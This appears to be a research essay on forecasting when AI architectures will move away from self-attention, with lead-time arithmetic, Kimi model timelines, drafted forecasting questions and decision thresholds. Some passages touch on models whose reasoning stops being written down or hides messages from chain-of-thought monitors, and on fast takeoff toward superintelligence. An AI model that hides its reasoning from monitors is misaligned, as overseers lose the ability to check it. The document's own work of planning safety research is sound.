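If *n* forecasts are equally good and their errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging them helps as much as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Ten AI forecasts are worth only about 1.2 independent ones if the correlation is 0.8, and about 3.6 if it is 0.2. A group that uses AI forecasters should therefore measure the correlation on questions that have already resolved, and add a few human specialists in AI architecture even if each forecasts slightly worse. Asking one system the "all" and "at least one" questions in separate sessions would catch careless errors for $16, but not a mistaken belief that every model had picked up from the same sources.

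## Getting an answer early enough to change research

The Frankle–Rush wager ends on 1 January 2027. By then the public will have been able to download Kimi K3, which uses self-attention in only about a quarter of its layers, for five months. A researcher who waited for the wager's result before studying such models would start long after other people had started using them.

A warning helps only if there is time to act on it. If *W* is the date of the warning, *R* is the time it takes to redirect research, and *N* is the date when the new systems start to matter, the condition is

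*W* + *R* ≤ *N*.

The lead time is the gap between *W* and *N*, and it must be at least as long as *R*. *W* can fall well before a question resolves, because it requires only enough evidence to change what a researcher does. *N* depends on the researcher. For someone who studies attention heads, *N* is when models that mostly lack them become important enough to need studying. For someone who monitors chains of thought, it is when a model capable of serious harm stops writing its reasoning down.

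### How long redirection takes

Grant timetables give a partial estimate of *R*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) funds alignment research through the Alignment Project. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the first round would open on 30 July 2025, close six weeks later and produce decisions by 19 November, 16 weeks after opening. The UK government announced the first awards in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* on 20 February 2026, 29 weeks after opening, though some applicants may have heard earlier. UK AISI had more than 800 applications to review and shortlisted 101, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

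Missing a funding round can delay a researcher longer than the review does. Moonshot released Kimi Linear, the small model from which it developed K3, on 30 October 2025, seven weeks after the deadline for AISI's first round. AISI planned to open its next round in summer 2026. If that round opened on 1 July and took as long as the first, a researcher convinced by Kimi Linear would get the money in late January 2027.

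Other routes are faster. For a fund that opened in March 2025, UK AISI promised a shortlist within two to four weeks, about two weeks to prepare a full application, and a decision within another four weeks. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) promised a first answer within two weeks and aimed for a decision about two months after the full proposal. The single projects it funds typically run for six months to two years.

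These figures give a rough range for *R*. At the fast end, a decision takes eight weeks, signing the agreement and starting take four, and the project takes six months, for a total of about 38 weeks. At the slow end, the award takes almost seven months, starting takes another, and the project takes two years, for a total of about 32 months. Neither total includes hiring people or turning a finished paper into a technique that an AI company uses. A group that can spend its money freely could skip the grant and save several months.

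How early an answer is needed also depends on the topic, because a funder may have to change its priorities first. Open Philanthropy was especially eager to fund work on hidden messages in chains of thought, so someone worried about unreadable reasoning could have applied right away. It set a high bar for new kinds of transparent architecture and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. A researcher preparing for a shift away from language models might have had to persuade the funder that such work was worth supporting.

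### The Kimi models by date

Raschka calls K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, essentially a scaled-up production version of the 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear. Kimi Linear has 20 layers of Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) and 7 of self-attention, so 26% of its layers are self-attention, the same share as in K3. Raschka says the only new component in K3 was a way of compressing the experts. A researcher who had built tools for Kimi Linear would have found little new in K3's design, although K3's size could still have caused problems.

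The dates in this table come from Raschka's notes and gallery, apart from the wager's.

| Event | Date | Months before K3's weights | Months before the wager ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba releases Qwen3 Next, a hybrid | 9 Sep 2025 | 11 | 16 |
| MiniMax's flagship returns to full self-attention | 23 Oct 2025 | 9 | 14 |
| Moonshot releases Kimi Linear | 30 Oct 2025 | 9 | 14 |
| Nvidia releases Nemotron 3 Nano, a hybrid | 4 Dec 2025 | 8 | 13 |
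| Moonshot releases a flagship with self-attention in all 61 layers | 27 Jan 2026 | 6 | 11 |
| Moonshot releases K3's weights | 27 Jul 2026 | 0 | 5 |
| Moonshot releases K3.1 Pro's weights | 4 Nov 2026 | – | 2 |
| Frankle–Rush wager ends | 1 Jan 2027 | – | 0 |

A 38-week project, the fastest kind of redirection, would have ended on 23 July 2026 if it had begun the day Moonshot released the small model, Kimi Linear. That would have been just in time, four days before K3's weights came out. The same project would end in April 2027 if it began with K3, and in late September 2027 if it waited for the wager to be settled.

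The warning was hard to act on, though. A week before it, according to Raschka, the Chinese company MiniMax had gone back to full self-attention in its flagship, and three months after it, Moonshot itself released a flagship without KDA. But Qwen3 Next had already combined fixed-memory layers with self-attention in the same three-to-one ratio as Kimi Linear. By the end of October, anyone following hybrids in general, rather than KDA in particular, had seen two companies try nearly the same design. That seems enough to justify a small project on fixed-memory layers, but not abandoning work on attention heads.

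### How fast the deadline moves

While researchers retool, the models they are preparing for keep improving. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate the length of task that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need. For METR's mostly software tasks, that length doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. It is now up to 27 hours for public models. If that rate continued, it would double 2.5 times during a nine-month project, so a project that began with such models would end with models that can complete tasks of about 150 hours.

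The post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, calculated the same tenfold yearly rate and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of compute spending. By November 2026 the slowdown had not appeared.

Benchmarks may exaggerate how quickly models become useful for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) takes estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on METR's trend, and compares them with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. If *N* is the date when a new system can do months of messy work unsupervised, *N* may be further away than the benchmark suggests.

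Faster AI research could bring it closer again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) Outsiders can't check this fully because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

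Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of overall progress requires making researchers' labour about ten times as productive. Progress comes partly from adding computing power, which AI has not accelerated, so algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Better algorithms require experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive (the square of two to three). New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate further. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year.

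Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he used to, but thinks an accelerating explosion is far from inevitable. Computing power for experiments could still become a bottleneck, and companies may find some better algorithms only when they train at a larger scale.

Even a steady doubling of the speed of progress would upset many plans. If a group expects a shift after four more years of progress at the old speed, doubling the speed would bring it in two years, before a 32-month redirection of research could finish. Safety researchers can use the same AI tools to shorten their projects, but they would still have to wait for grant panels that meet every two months.

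### A ladder of earlier indicators

A question about the first AGI can't be answered before the first AGI exists. If that is also when the research is needed, *W* equals *N* and the condition fails for any redirection that takes time. The answer could come even later. If the first AGI is a system made of several models, Manifold's question on whether it will be a transformer resolves according to the model that does most of the reasoning and planning, and the question's creator would consult technical sources to identify that model.

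Earlier warnings have to come from events that lead up to the shift. A new approach typically appears first in a small-scale paper, then in a replication by another team, then in an open model near the frontier, and finally in a leading model that people use.

A paper that tests a new design at small scale gives researchers the most time to respond. Geiping's looped model came out in early 2025, more than a year before GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly loops part of its network. But most designs that look promising at small scale, such as Eagle 7B's, are never used in a leading model.

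Waiting for a replication can take only a few weeks, as with the seven weeks between Qwen3 Next and Kimi Linear, and it reduces the risk that the first result depended on one company's data or on a mistake. Replications can also mislead, since two companies may both want to process long texts with less computation, while a company with more computing power has no such need. Replications can also keep appearing long after they are useful as a warning, as with GLM-5.3-Flash, another developer's model that now uses KDA.

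An open model near the frontier proves that the design works at a large scale, and researchers can examine how it works. In the Kimi case, waiting for this proof used up all nine months. Such a model can still be a false alarm, because the company can reverse its choice in the next release, as MiniMax did when it returned to self-attention.

The open model may also never be released. If the report about Astra is right, looping skipped this step, and anyone who expected every step to occur would still have been waiting for an open model when Astra came out. A leading deployed model is the most reliable indicator, provided its developer reveals the design, but by then the researcher has no lead time.

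People who plan coastal defences face a similar timing problem. They choose something to monitor, called a signpost, and the reading at which work must begin, called a trigger. Suppose a sea wall can withstand another 300 millimetres of sea-level rise, a replacement takes 20 years to build, and the sea could rise up to 10 millimetres a year. Work has to begin by the time the sea has risen 100 millimetres, because the sea could rise another 200 during construction.

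This works for sea level because sea level changes gradually and anyone can measure it. The share of self-attention in Moonshot's flagship models went from 100% in January 2026 to 26% in July in one step, so a trigger at 50% would have gone off only on the day K3 came out. The signpost should therefore be the share in a company's research models, which reached 26% nine months earlier. Those models are, however, a less reliable guide to what the company will sell.

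### If a new paradigm arrives quickly

Steven Byrnes describes a future in which most of these indicators would come too late or not at all. In *Foom and doom 1*, he guesses that once a new kind of AI does anything impressive that looks like a step towards AGI, superintelligence will take only zero to 30 more person-years of research. He thinks two calendar years is a high estimate for this period, and that a single training run might go from the first impressive result to superintelligence. He also expects that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system, so nobody would see a company build an enormous data center first.

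Byrnes argues that language models became useful early because they copy what people have written. A system that doesn't copy has to work everything out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Such a system will attract little money or attention until it can do something that language models can't, and Byrnes thinks most of the difficult work will be over by then. The small-scale papers would exist but would look like many other papers about toy systems. The more reliable indicators could all appear within months of each other, and the new system might never go on sale.

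In a comment on the post, Ryan Greenblatt replies that weaker versions of the new paradigm will come first. He thinks developers will probably combine these versions with language models, partly continuing existing trends, and will run them on huge clusters before anyone makes them efficient. He expects that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

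The history of Go gives each of them some support. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, a version of AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat better than the best. But Go programs had taken many years to pass through the human range, and earlier ones did well with human heuristics and imitation. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes about 30 to 300 times as much compute.

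For AI in general, he expects each tenfold increase in compute to add only about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability once AIs match top humans. His Go example covers a gain of 5.5 standard deviations. If that rate held throughout, the same gain would take 10^(5.5/1.2), or nearly 40,000, times as much compute. Scaling up that much would take time and be hard to do in secret.

Byrnes doubts that mixing in imitation would help. He argues that if someone's brain made her repeat whatever she heard, it would hinder her understanding. He compares language models with the older Go programs and the new paradigm with AlphaGo. Greenblatt points out that this comparison suggests a slower change than Byrnes expects. If the comparison holds, language models would first automate a large part of human work, and the new paradigm would then need a year or two and vast computing resources to beat the best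 humans.

Another commenter argues that evolution must have built the brain in steps that were each useful, so partial copies should be useful too. The reply is that engineers also developed the steam engine step by step, yet someone copying a modern one part by part might have nothing that works until the last part is in place. This answers the evolutionary argument well, because researchers needn't copy the brain in the order it evolved. But it gives no reason to think that the part needed to make a copy work will be the last one they find.

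Greenblatt seems more likely to be right about weaker versions of the shift, because hybrids and looped models both appeared at small scale first. But he expects the transition to take between six months and a few years, with some chance of a decade. Six months is shorter than the 38 weeks that the fastest redirection of research took, so even a gradual change might not leave enough time.

Ineffable Intelligence, the company of the AlphaGo researcher David Silver, could test this. Silver calls human data a fossil fuel and wants systems to learn from experience. FutureSearch's median date for the company's first frontier model is October 2036, and the early end of the range is August 2029. The early date is about 32 months after December 2026, which is barely enough time for the slowest redirection of research. The forecast is for a model that a ranking or outside experts could recognise as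 near the frontier, and that might come well after the decisive research result. FutureSearch recommends watching the company's reinforcement-learning results.

If Byrnes is right, no public question is likely to give enough warning. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, in Astral Codex Ten, says that all the necessary alignment theory would have to be ready before a sudden takeoff, "prepared blindly without any experimental trial-and-error". Byrnes is trying to prepare in this way by studying how human social instincts work, to find reward functions that would make a brain-like AI care about people (*Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*). Such work has to start before any indicator appears, so a field that takes his scenario seriously should fund some of it whatever the forecasts show.

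### When a moving price can serve as the warning

A forecast can move months before its question resolves, and that movement can be an early warning. But on a question about whether the transformer will keep its lead until a fixed date, the probability of Yes should rise as the date approaches, even without any news, so it can rise even while forecasters are becoming more doubtful about the transformer.

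One way to allow for this is to convert the price into a monthly risk. If the price is *P* and *m* months remain, a constant risk of losing the lead would be

*h* = −ln(*P*)/*m* per month.

The Manifold price for the Frankle–Rush wager was 56% in August 2025, with about 16.5 months left, which implies a risk of 3.5% a month. At that rate, the price would have reached 74% by mid-April 2026. It was actually 64%, which implies 5.3% a month. The implied monthly risk therefore rose by half even though the price rose eight points, over a period that included the release of Kimi Linear.

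The implied risk rose on Manifold but almost disappeared on Metaculus. The Metaculus forecast for January 2027 was 72% in October 2024 (Metaculus), which implies a risk of about 1.2% a month. By October 2025 it had reached 98% (Metaculus), which implies about 0.14% a month. Manifold's thin market was the weaker evidence, and any doubt about how its bettors would classify a hybrid wouldn't shrink as the deadline approached.

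A question's price also doesn't reflect changes that wouldn't affect how it resolves. K3 would probably count as "Transformer-like", so even traders who foresaw its whole design in October 2025 would have had no reason to sell. A price near 100% would have been correct, but it wouldn't have helped a researcher who studies attention heads.

The price is more useful when the question asks about the next step on the ladder and traders can point to the news that moved the price. On the day Kimi Linear came out in October 2025, someone could have asked whether any Moonshot flagship released by the end of 2026 would use self-attention in fewer than half of its layers. Traders could have raised the price that month, leaving time for a nine-month project before K3's release resolved the question Yes in July 2026. The wording would have mattered a great deal, because a question about Moonshot's *next*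 flagship would have resolved No in January 2026, giving false reassurance six months before K3.

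## A worked set of questions and a rule for acting on them

Suppose a small research group studies attention heads and wants to know when to start preparing for models that mostly lack them. Its first idea for a forecasting question is "Will LLMs be replaced by 2029?"

### From a loose draft to a finished question

The most ambiguous word in the group's first draft is the verb, "replaced". It could mean that a rival design wins on benchmarks, that companies stop training language models, or that most users have moved to something else. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives a milder example, whether the taxi company Waymo will "expand" to London. That could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, which would happen months apart. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock,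 in which a question is clear enough if a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event had happened. The first draft fails this test because even a clairvoyant who saw all of 2029 wouldn't know which meaning of "replaced" to apply.

In its second draft, the group asks about the one change that would affect its own work: "Will a leading language model use self-attention in fewer than half of its layers by 2029?" This avoids the ambiguity of "replaced", but the threshold is badly chosen. Kimi K3.1 Pro already uses self-attention in only 26% of its layers, so the question could resolve Yes almost as soon as it opened. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists this mistake, "failed parameter tuning", among six common drafting failures.

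The group lowers the threshold to 10%. It should choose this number by deciding at what share of self-attention it would change its work, even if the resulting forecast is 15%. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, instead tell their question-writing AI to pick the threshold with the most uncertainty, ideally one that gives a forecast between 30% and 70%. This suits their purpose of testing forecasters, and they treat relevance to decisions as secondary.

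The third draft has to define "leading". Sempere defines a leading lab as one that has, within the last two years, done a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at the time. That definition is precise, but companies rarely publish the size of their training runs. The group instead uses the top ten of a public ranking, which makes the question easier to settle and less dependent on which model ranks first. The group also replaces "by 2029", which could mean the start or the end of the year, with four fixed dates.

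A fourth revision deals with secrecy. A draft can pass Tetlock's test and still be impossible to resolve, because a clairvoyant could see inside GPT-6 Astra but the person who settles the question can't. The group's questions are therefore about what public evidence will show, and their titles state this. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* warns against a headline that makes a stronger claim than the resolution criteria. Metaculus also assumes that a question is about the true answer, rather than what a particular source reports, unless the author says otherwise.

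In the last revision, the group names a resolver. Metaculus doesn't let authors resolve their own questions, but its staff can rely on what an outside body publishes, so the group recruits three engineers to publish a finding. It also gives them a one-sentence statement of the question's intent, which they can use to judge designs that nobody foresaw. *Systematizing Epistemics* contrasts writing the details up front with stating principles and deciding the details later. A question that runs for two years needs some of both.

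| Part | Finished text |
|---|---|
| Title | Will public evidence show, by January 1, 2029, that a top-ten language model uses self-attention in under 10% of its mixing layers? |
| Background | Self-attention lets a model look up individual earlier tokens. The original transformer of 2017 used it in every layer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on November 4, 2026, uses it in 24 of 93 layers (26%). |
| Intent | To detect models in which research on attention heads would explain little of how information moves between tokens. |
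| Definitions | A mixing layer moves information between tokens. It counts as self-attention if it keeps separate entries for individual earlier tokens and lets later tokens look them up, even if it keeps or selects only some of them. Any model in the ranking counts as a language model. Count each layer once, however often the model runs it. A layer that contains both self-attention and another mixing method counts as self-attention. |
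| Named cases | At or above 10%: DeepSeek V3, Gemma 3 and a text-diffusion model built on an ordinary transformer (all 100%), Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro (26%), Nemotron 3 Super (17%), Nemotron-H (14% to 16%, depending on the model's size). Below 10%: Eagle 7B (0%). |
| Source | Ranking: Chatbot Arena's overall text ranking or, if it closes, the public ranking that covers the most developers. Design: the model's configuration file, or a technical report or written statement from its developer that gives the number of layers of each kind. News reports alone don't count. |
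| Date | The model must be in the top ten at 12:00 UTC on July 1, 2027, January 1, 2028, July 1, 2028 or January 1, 2029. If the site corrects a ranking within 30 days, the corrected version counts. |
| Default | No, if no qualifying evidence is public by 12:00 UTC on January 1, 2029. The panel also reports how many of the top ten had secret designs on each date. |
| Resolver | Three named engineers who have agreed to serve and will not bet on the question. They publish their reasoning and its weakest step, and the platform resolves the question from their finding. |

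The source row requires a layer count because Metaculus's checklist discourages questions that depend on someone using particular words. Whether a company calls its model a transformer therefore doesn't affect the result. The request for the weakest step comes from Bosse and colleagues, whose automated resolver must write an argument that would convince someone who had just lost money on the question, and then identify where it might be wrong.

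A No could also mean that companies kept the change secret, so the panel counts how many of the top ten designs are secret. A No would be fairly reassuring if two were secret, but we would learn very little from it if nine were.

### Companion questions

The finished question covers only architecture, and it may resolve too late to help. The short-form questions below cover the other kinds of change and an earlier step towards a change in architecture. Each would need its own definitions before anyone posted it.

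| Change | Question | Last date | Source | Research decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, early sign | Will at least two of Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Moonshot AI and Nvidia each release, from January 1, 2027, an open-weight language model with 30 billion or more parameters and self-attention in under 10% of its mixing layers? | December 31, 2027 | Configuration files | Whether to adapt tools for attention heads to fixed-memory layers |
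| Medium of reasoning | Will a public model solve half of the problems that take a person 15 minutes, without writing any reasoning? | September 30, 2027 | A repeat of the tests by Ward and colleagues | Whether to move effort from monitoring written reasoning to decoding internal states |
| Training method | Will a developer in the top ten sell a model that keeps weight changes from one customer's work for that customer's later sessions? | June 30, 2028 | Developers' documentation | Whether to repeat safety tests after release |
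| Source of capability | Will the best open model reliably solve at least 20 of 200 chosen problems that its pretrained version fails in all of 1,000 attempts? | December 31, 2028 | The research group's own runs | Whether to keep relying on character learned from human text |
| Role of the language model | Will a developer in the top ten describe an agent whose actions a separately trained planner chooses? | December 31, 2029 | Technical reports and system cards | Whether to run safety tests on the planner |

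The first companion question can be resolved from open weights alone, because a configuration file can list the self-attention layers by number, as SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* shows for Kimi K3. The question names five developers so that an outsider can't trigger a Yes by removing the attention layers from an existing model and uploading the result. However, it would miss the change if a sixth company made it first.

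The question about 15-minute problems measures behaviour instead of design, so it can be resolved even if a company reveals nothing about its network. Its threshold is well above the roughly 10 minutes that the trend found by Ward and colleagues would reach by the deadline. Its weakness is that nobody has promised to repeat these tests, and Bosse and colleagues warn against relying on a report that may never appear. Whoever posts the question should set aside money to run the tests.

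The question about the source of capability also needs a budget, since it requires 1,000 attempts at each of 200 problems, or 200,000 in total. The question about customers' weight changes should be easy to settle, because companies advertise features they charge for.

### Testing a draft on invented outcomes

Before posting a question, its writer can invent ten possible futures and ask several people to decide independently how the question would resolve in each. Since everyone has the same facts, any disagreement is about the wording.

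One invented outcome for the group's main question could be a model in which every layer contains a few attention heads alongside Mamba-2 units. Its share of self-attention could be counted as 100% or as much less. Another could be a looped model with 40 mixing layers, three of which use self-attention and run four times each, while the rest run once. Its share is 3 out of 40 (7.5%) if forecasters count layers, but 12 out of 49 (24%) if they count passes. The last two sentences of the definitions are meant to settle these cases.

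With five testers, each outcome gives ten pairs of answers to compare. Suppose the testers agree on eight of ten outcomes, split three to two on the mixed layers and split four to one on the loop. The splits produce six and four disagreeing pairs, so 10 of the 100 pairs disagree. After fixing the wording, the writer should test it on new outcomes, because retesting the old ones would show only that the fixes work on the cases they were written for.

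Asking a language model whether the wording looks ambiguous is a poor substitute. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave four models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket questions, half of which had led to disputes. The models identified the disputed questions with 40% to 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But with web search, the best models matched the final ruling on about 90% of 259 disputed questions.

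Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from events, such as conflicting reports or late confirmation, rather than from unclear rules. So the invented outcomes should include messy evidence as well as strange designs. For example, a newspaper could report that a closed model has almost no self-attention while the company stays silent, or the ranking site could shut down a month before the deadline.

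Language models can settle the questions cheaply, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three models settle 1,189 Kalshi questions using the same search results. When the models voted independently, with more weight given to more confident answers, they were right 83.4% of the time, one percentage point better than the best single model. When they read each other's arguments and could change their answers, accuracy fell to about 76%, because models that had been right switched to other models' confident wrong answers. Testers of a draft should therefore all answer before they confer.

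The models also tended to be wrong on the same questions. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's Llama was wrong too 77% of the time. Unanimous and confident answers were right 97.9% of the time, but they covered only 47% of the questions. This implies an accuracy of about 71% on the rest. On questions about companies, the weighted vote was right only 58% of the time. Questions about AI architecture are often about companies, so a person should check the answers even when the models agree.

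### Automated writing and settling

Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch automated the whole process. They started with 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, and had AI agents search the web and propose 14,073 rough questions. Other agents added definitions and sources. Separate checkers then judged whether each question was worth forecasting, whether it was unambiguous, and whether an AI could settle it. A question had to get the top mark on all three. After they removed duplicates, 1,499 were left, about one in nine of the rough questions.

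Three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro settled the questions, and a fourth agent, based on Claude Opus 4.5, decided the 131 on which they disagreed. The two copies with identical instructions disagreed with each other 70 times, while each disagreed with the third, which had different instructions, about 100 times. Someone testing a draft with language models should therefore vary the instructions as well as the models.

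An expert then settled 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, taking 13 minutes each on average. Three should have been annulled, but the resolver had caught only one of them. It had also given two wrong answers, making four errors in total. Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions need annulling (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%), compared with about 8% on Metaculus. They estimate that the resolver is wrong 4.9% of the time (1.6% to 9.8%). Both estimates are slightly above the raw counts because they allow for the small sample.

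These are good results, but a question about AI design in 2029 would probably do worse. All of the questions in the study were due to resolve within about three months, and most were about politics, regulation, markets or courts. Outside forecasters who read 149 of them rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, about twice the estimated annulment rate. The resolver also had trouble showing that something obscure had *not* happened, and Gemini often accepted a search snippet without checking that the rules allowed the source. Both problems would make it hard to resolve a question about a secret change of architecture.

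Automation could still produce a good first draft of all five companion questions in an afternoon. The group would then have to check that each question is relevant to a decision, because none of the three checkers tests for that.

### Deciding in advance what to do

Before anyone knows the answer to a question, the group should write down what it will do after each possible answer. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

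The group puts the chance of a shift at 20%. It defines a shift as a top-ten model falling below 10% self-attention by January 2029, whether or not the public finds out. A Yes on the first companion question, about open models from two developers, sets off the group's alarm. The group expects the alarm to sound in 70% of cases where a shift is coming and 20% of cases where it isn't. The alarm might fail to sound if a closed developer switched first, as OpenAI reportedly did with looping. It might sound wrongly if two developers tried the design but the leaders never adopted it.

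Of 100 imagined futures, 20 contain a shift, and the alarm sounds in 14 of those 20. It also sounds in 16 of the 80 futures without a shift. So 14 of the 30 alarms are correct, and an alarm raises the chance of a shift from 20% to about 47%. If the alarm doesn't sound, the chance falls to 6 in 70, or about 9%.

Whether 47% is enough depends on what the group would do. Let *C* be the cost of acting if no shift comes, *B* the net benefit of acting if one does, and *p* the chance of a shift. Acting is better than doing nothing if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

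*p* > *C*/(*C* + *B*).

Suppose changing the group's whole research agenda would waste 12 months of work if no shift came and save 10 if one did. A small hedge, in which one researcher adapts the group's tools to a model with few self-attention layers, would waste one month in the first case and save three in the second.

| Action | Cost without a shift | Benefit with a shift | Threshold | Expected gain after an alarm | Expected gain without one |
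|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full change of agenda | 12 months | 10 months | 55% | −1.7 months | −10.1 months |
| Small hedge | 1 month | 3 months | 25% | +0.9 months | −0.7 months |

The alarm justifies the hedge but not the full change. The hedge wouldn't have been worthwhile at the original 20%, so the alarm changes the decision.

The thresholds compare each action with doing nothing, but once the hedge is worthwhile, the group should compare the full change with the hedge. The full change offers seven more months of benefit but risks wasting eleven more months, so the group should prefer it only when the chance is above 11/(11 + 7), or 61%, not as soon as it passes 55%.

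If a second alarm of the same quality were independent of the first, it would raise the chance of a shift from 47% to 75%, which is enough for the full change. But suppose that once the first alarm has sounded, the second follows in 90% of the cases with a shift and 70% of those without. The second alarm would then raise the chance only to 53%, and the group should stay with the hedge. Two questions that both react to the same new Nvidia model would be dependent in this way.

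Nobody can measure the 70% and the 20% well, because there have been so few shifts. With the other numbers unchanged, the hedge is still worthwhile after an alarm as long as false alarms occur in less than about 52% of the cases without a shift. The decision to make the full change is much more sensitive to the false alarm rate. If that rate were 10% instead of 20%, an alarm would raise the chance of a shift to 64%, and the group should change its whole agenda. A research group that is unsure of its numbers therefore has a good reason to hedge first.

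The same arithmetic limits how much time the group should spend on the questions. The alarm has a 30% chance of sounding, in which case the hedge is worth 0.87 months of work, so having the alarm is worth about 0.26 months, or eight days. If writing and checking the questions takes longer than that, the group should use someone else's questions or share the work with other groups.

The alarm question closes a year before the main question's last date. A year is enough time for a 38-week redirection but not for a 32-month one. A hedge also shortens a later full change, because the group would already have working tools.

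### When researchers reinterpret the trigger

When the alarm sounds, a researcher who has spent five years studying attention heads may object that the few remaining self-attention layers could still do most of the retrieval from earlier text. The researcher may well be right, but the group could have foreseen this objection when it wrote the rule. The group should specify in advance what evidence would justify ignoring an alarm, such as an experiment showing that the model loses most of its ability to recall earlier text when those layers are removed. Someone whose funding doesn't depend on the answer should judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

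Sometimes a rule needs changing, and experimental scientists have a good way to change it openly. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, registered their analysis plan before the experiment. They had planned to follow prices for 30 days, but the effects were so strong that they checked again after 60. They reported the change in the paper and posted an updated plan that lists every departure from the original.

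Parallel Forecast's *Guidelines* number the versions of definitions in forecasting questions, as programmers do with software. The group could do the same with its trigger. If version 1.0 sets the threshold at 10% and version 1.1 lowers it to 5%, the group should report what each version would have required for the rest of the period. Metaculus strongly discourages changes to a question once it is open and usually notes any changes publicly, so a posted question is harder to reinterpret than a private memo.

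The group should also set aside a month of one researcher's time in advance, so that the hedge starts automatically unless the group decides to ignore the alarm. Otherwise, the group could ignore it just because everyone was busy that month.

### When traders have a stake

Using a market price as the alarm could give a group warning before the event, but someone could also trade to set the alarm off. Rasooly and Rozzi tested how long the effect of such trading lasts. In each of 817 Manifold markets, they randomly chose whether to raise the price by five percentage points, lower it by five, or leave it alone. The gap between the raised and lowered groups began at 10 points and was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

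Prices recovered faster in busier markets. In markets with at least the median number of traders, prices reversed 33% of the push within a week, compared with 17% in the others. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets with fewer than ten traders, as well as markets due to resolve after 2025, which they thought might be easier to manipulate. Most markets about AI architecture have one or both of these features.

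Moving a price is also cheap. In a follow-up experiment with a currency that people could exchange for dollars, moving a price by four points cost $15.72 on average. If an alarm would release a $200,000 grant for work on fixed-memory layers, someone hoping for that grant could afford to move the price many times. Averaging the price over a month would barely help, because more than two thirds of the change in the experiment remained after 30 days.

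Employees of AI companies have a different kind of stake because they may know the answer. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, OpenAI fired an employee who had allegedly used confidential information to bet on prediction markets. An analysis of betting on OpenAI's products flagged 77 suspicious positions. *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* (Hively, 2026) reports that US authorities charged a Google employee with insider trading.

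Bets by insiders make a price more accurate, and Polymarket's chief executive has praised the incentive to reveal information. But these bets may come too late to help researchers. Before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date, and all of them had opened within 40 hours of the announcement. Companies and prosecutors are now punishing such bets, so a stable price is also weaker evidence that no insider knows of a change.

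An insider could do more harm by influencing the outcome. For example, an engineer who had bet on No could argue for keeping a configuration file private until after the deadline. Low limits on each trader's position would reduce the temptation, and so would using Metaculus, where forecasters have no money at stake.

The group's alarm avoids most of these problems because it depends on configuration files instead of a price. To fake it, two large companies would have to train and release real models. The group can still watch the price, but a jump should only prompt someone to spend an hour looking for the news behind it. If that person finds a new model with few self-attention layers, the group can check that finding. If there is no news, a trader may have caused the jump by spending $16.
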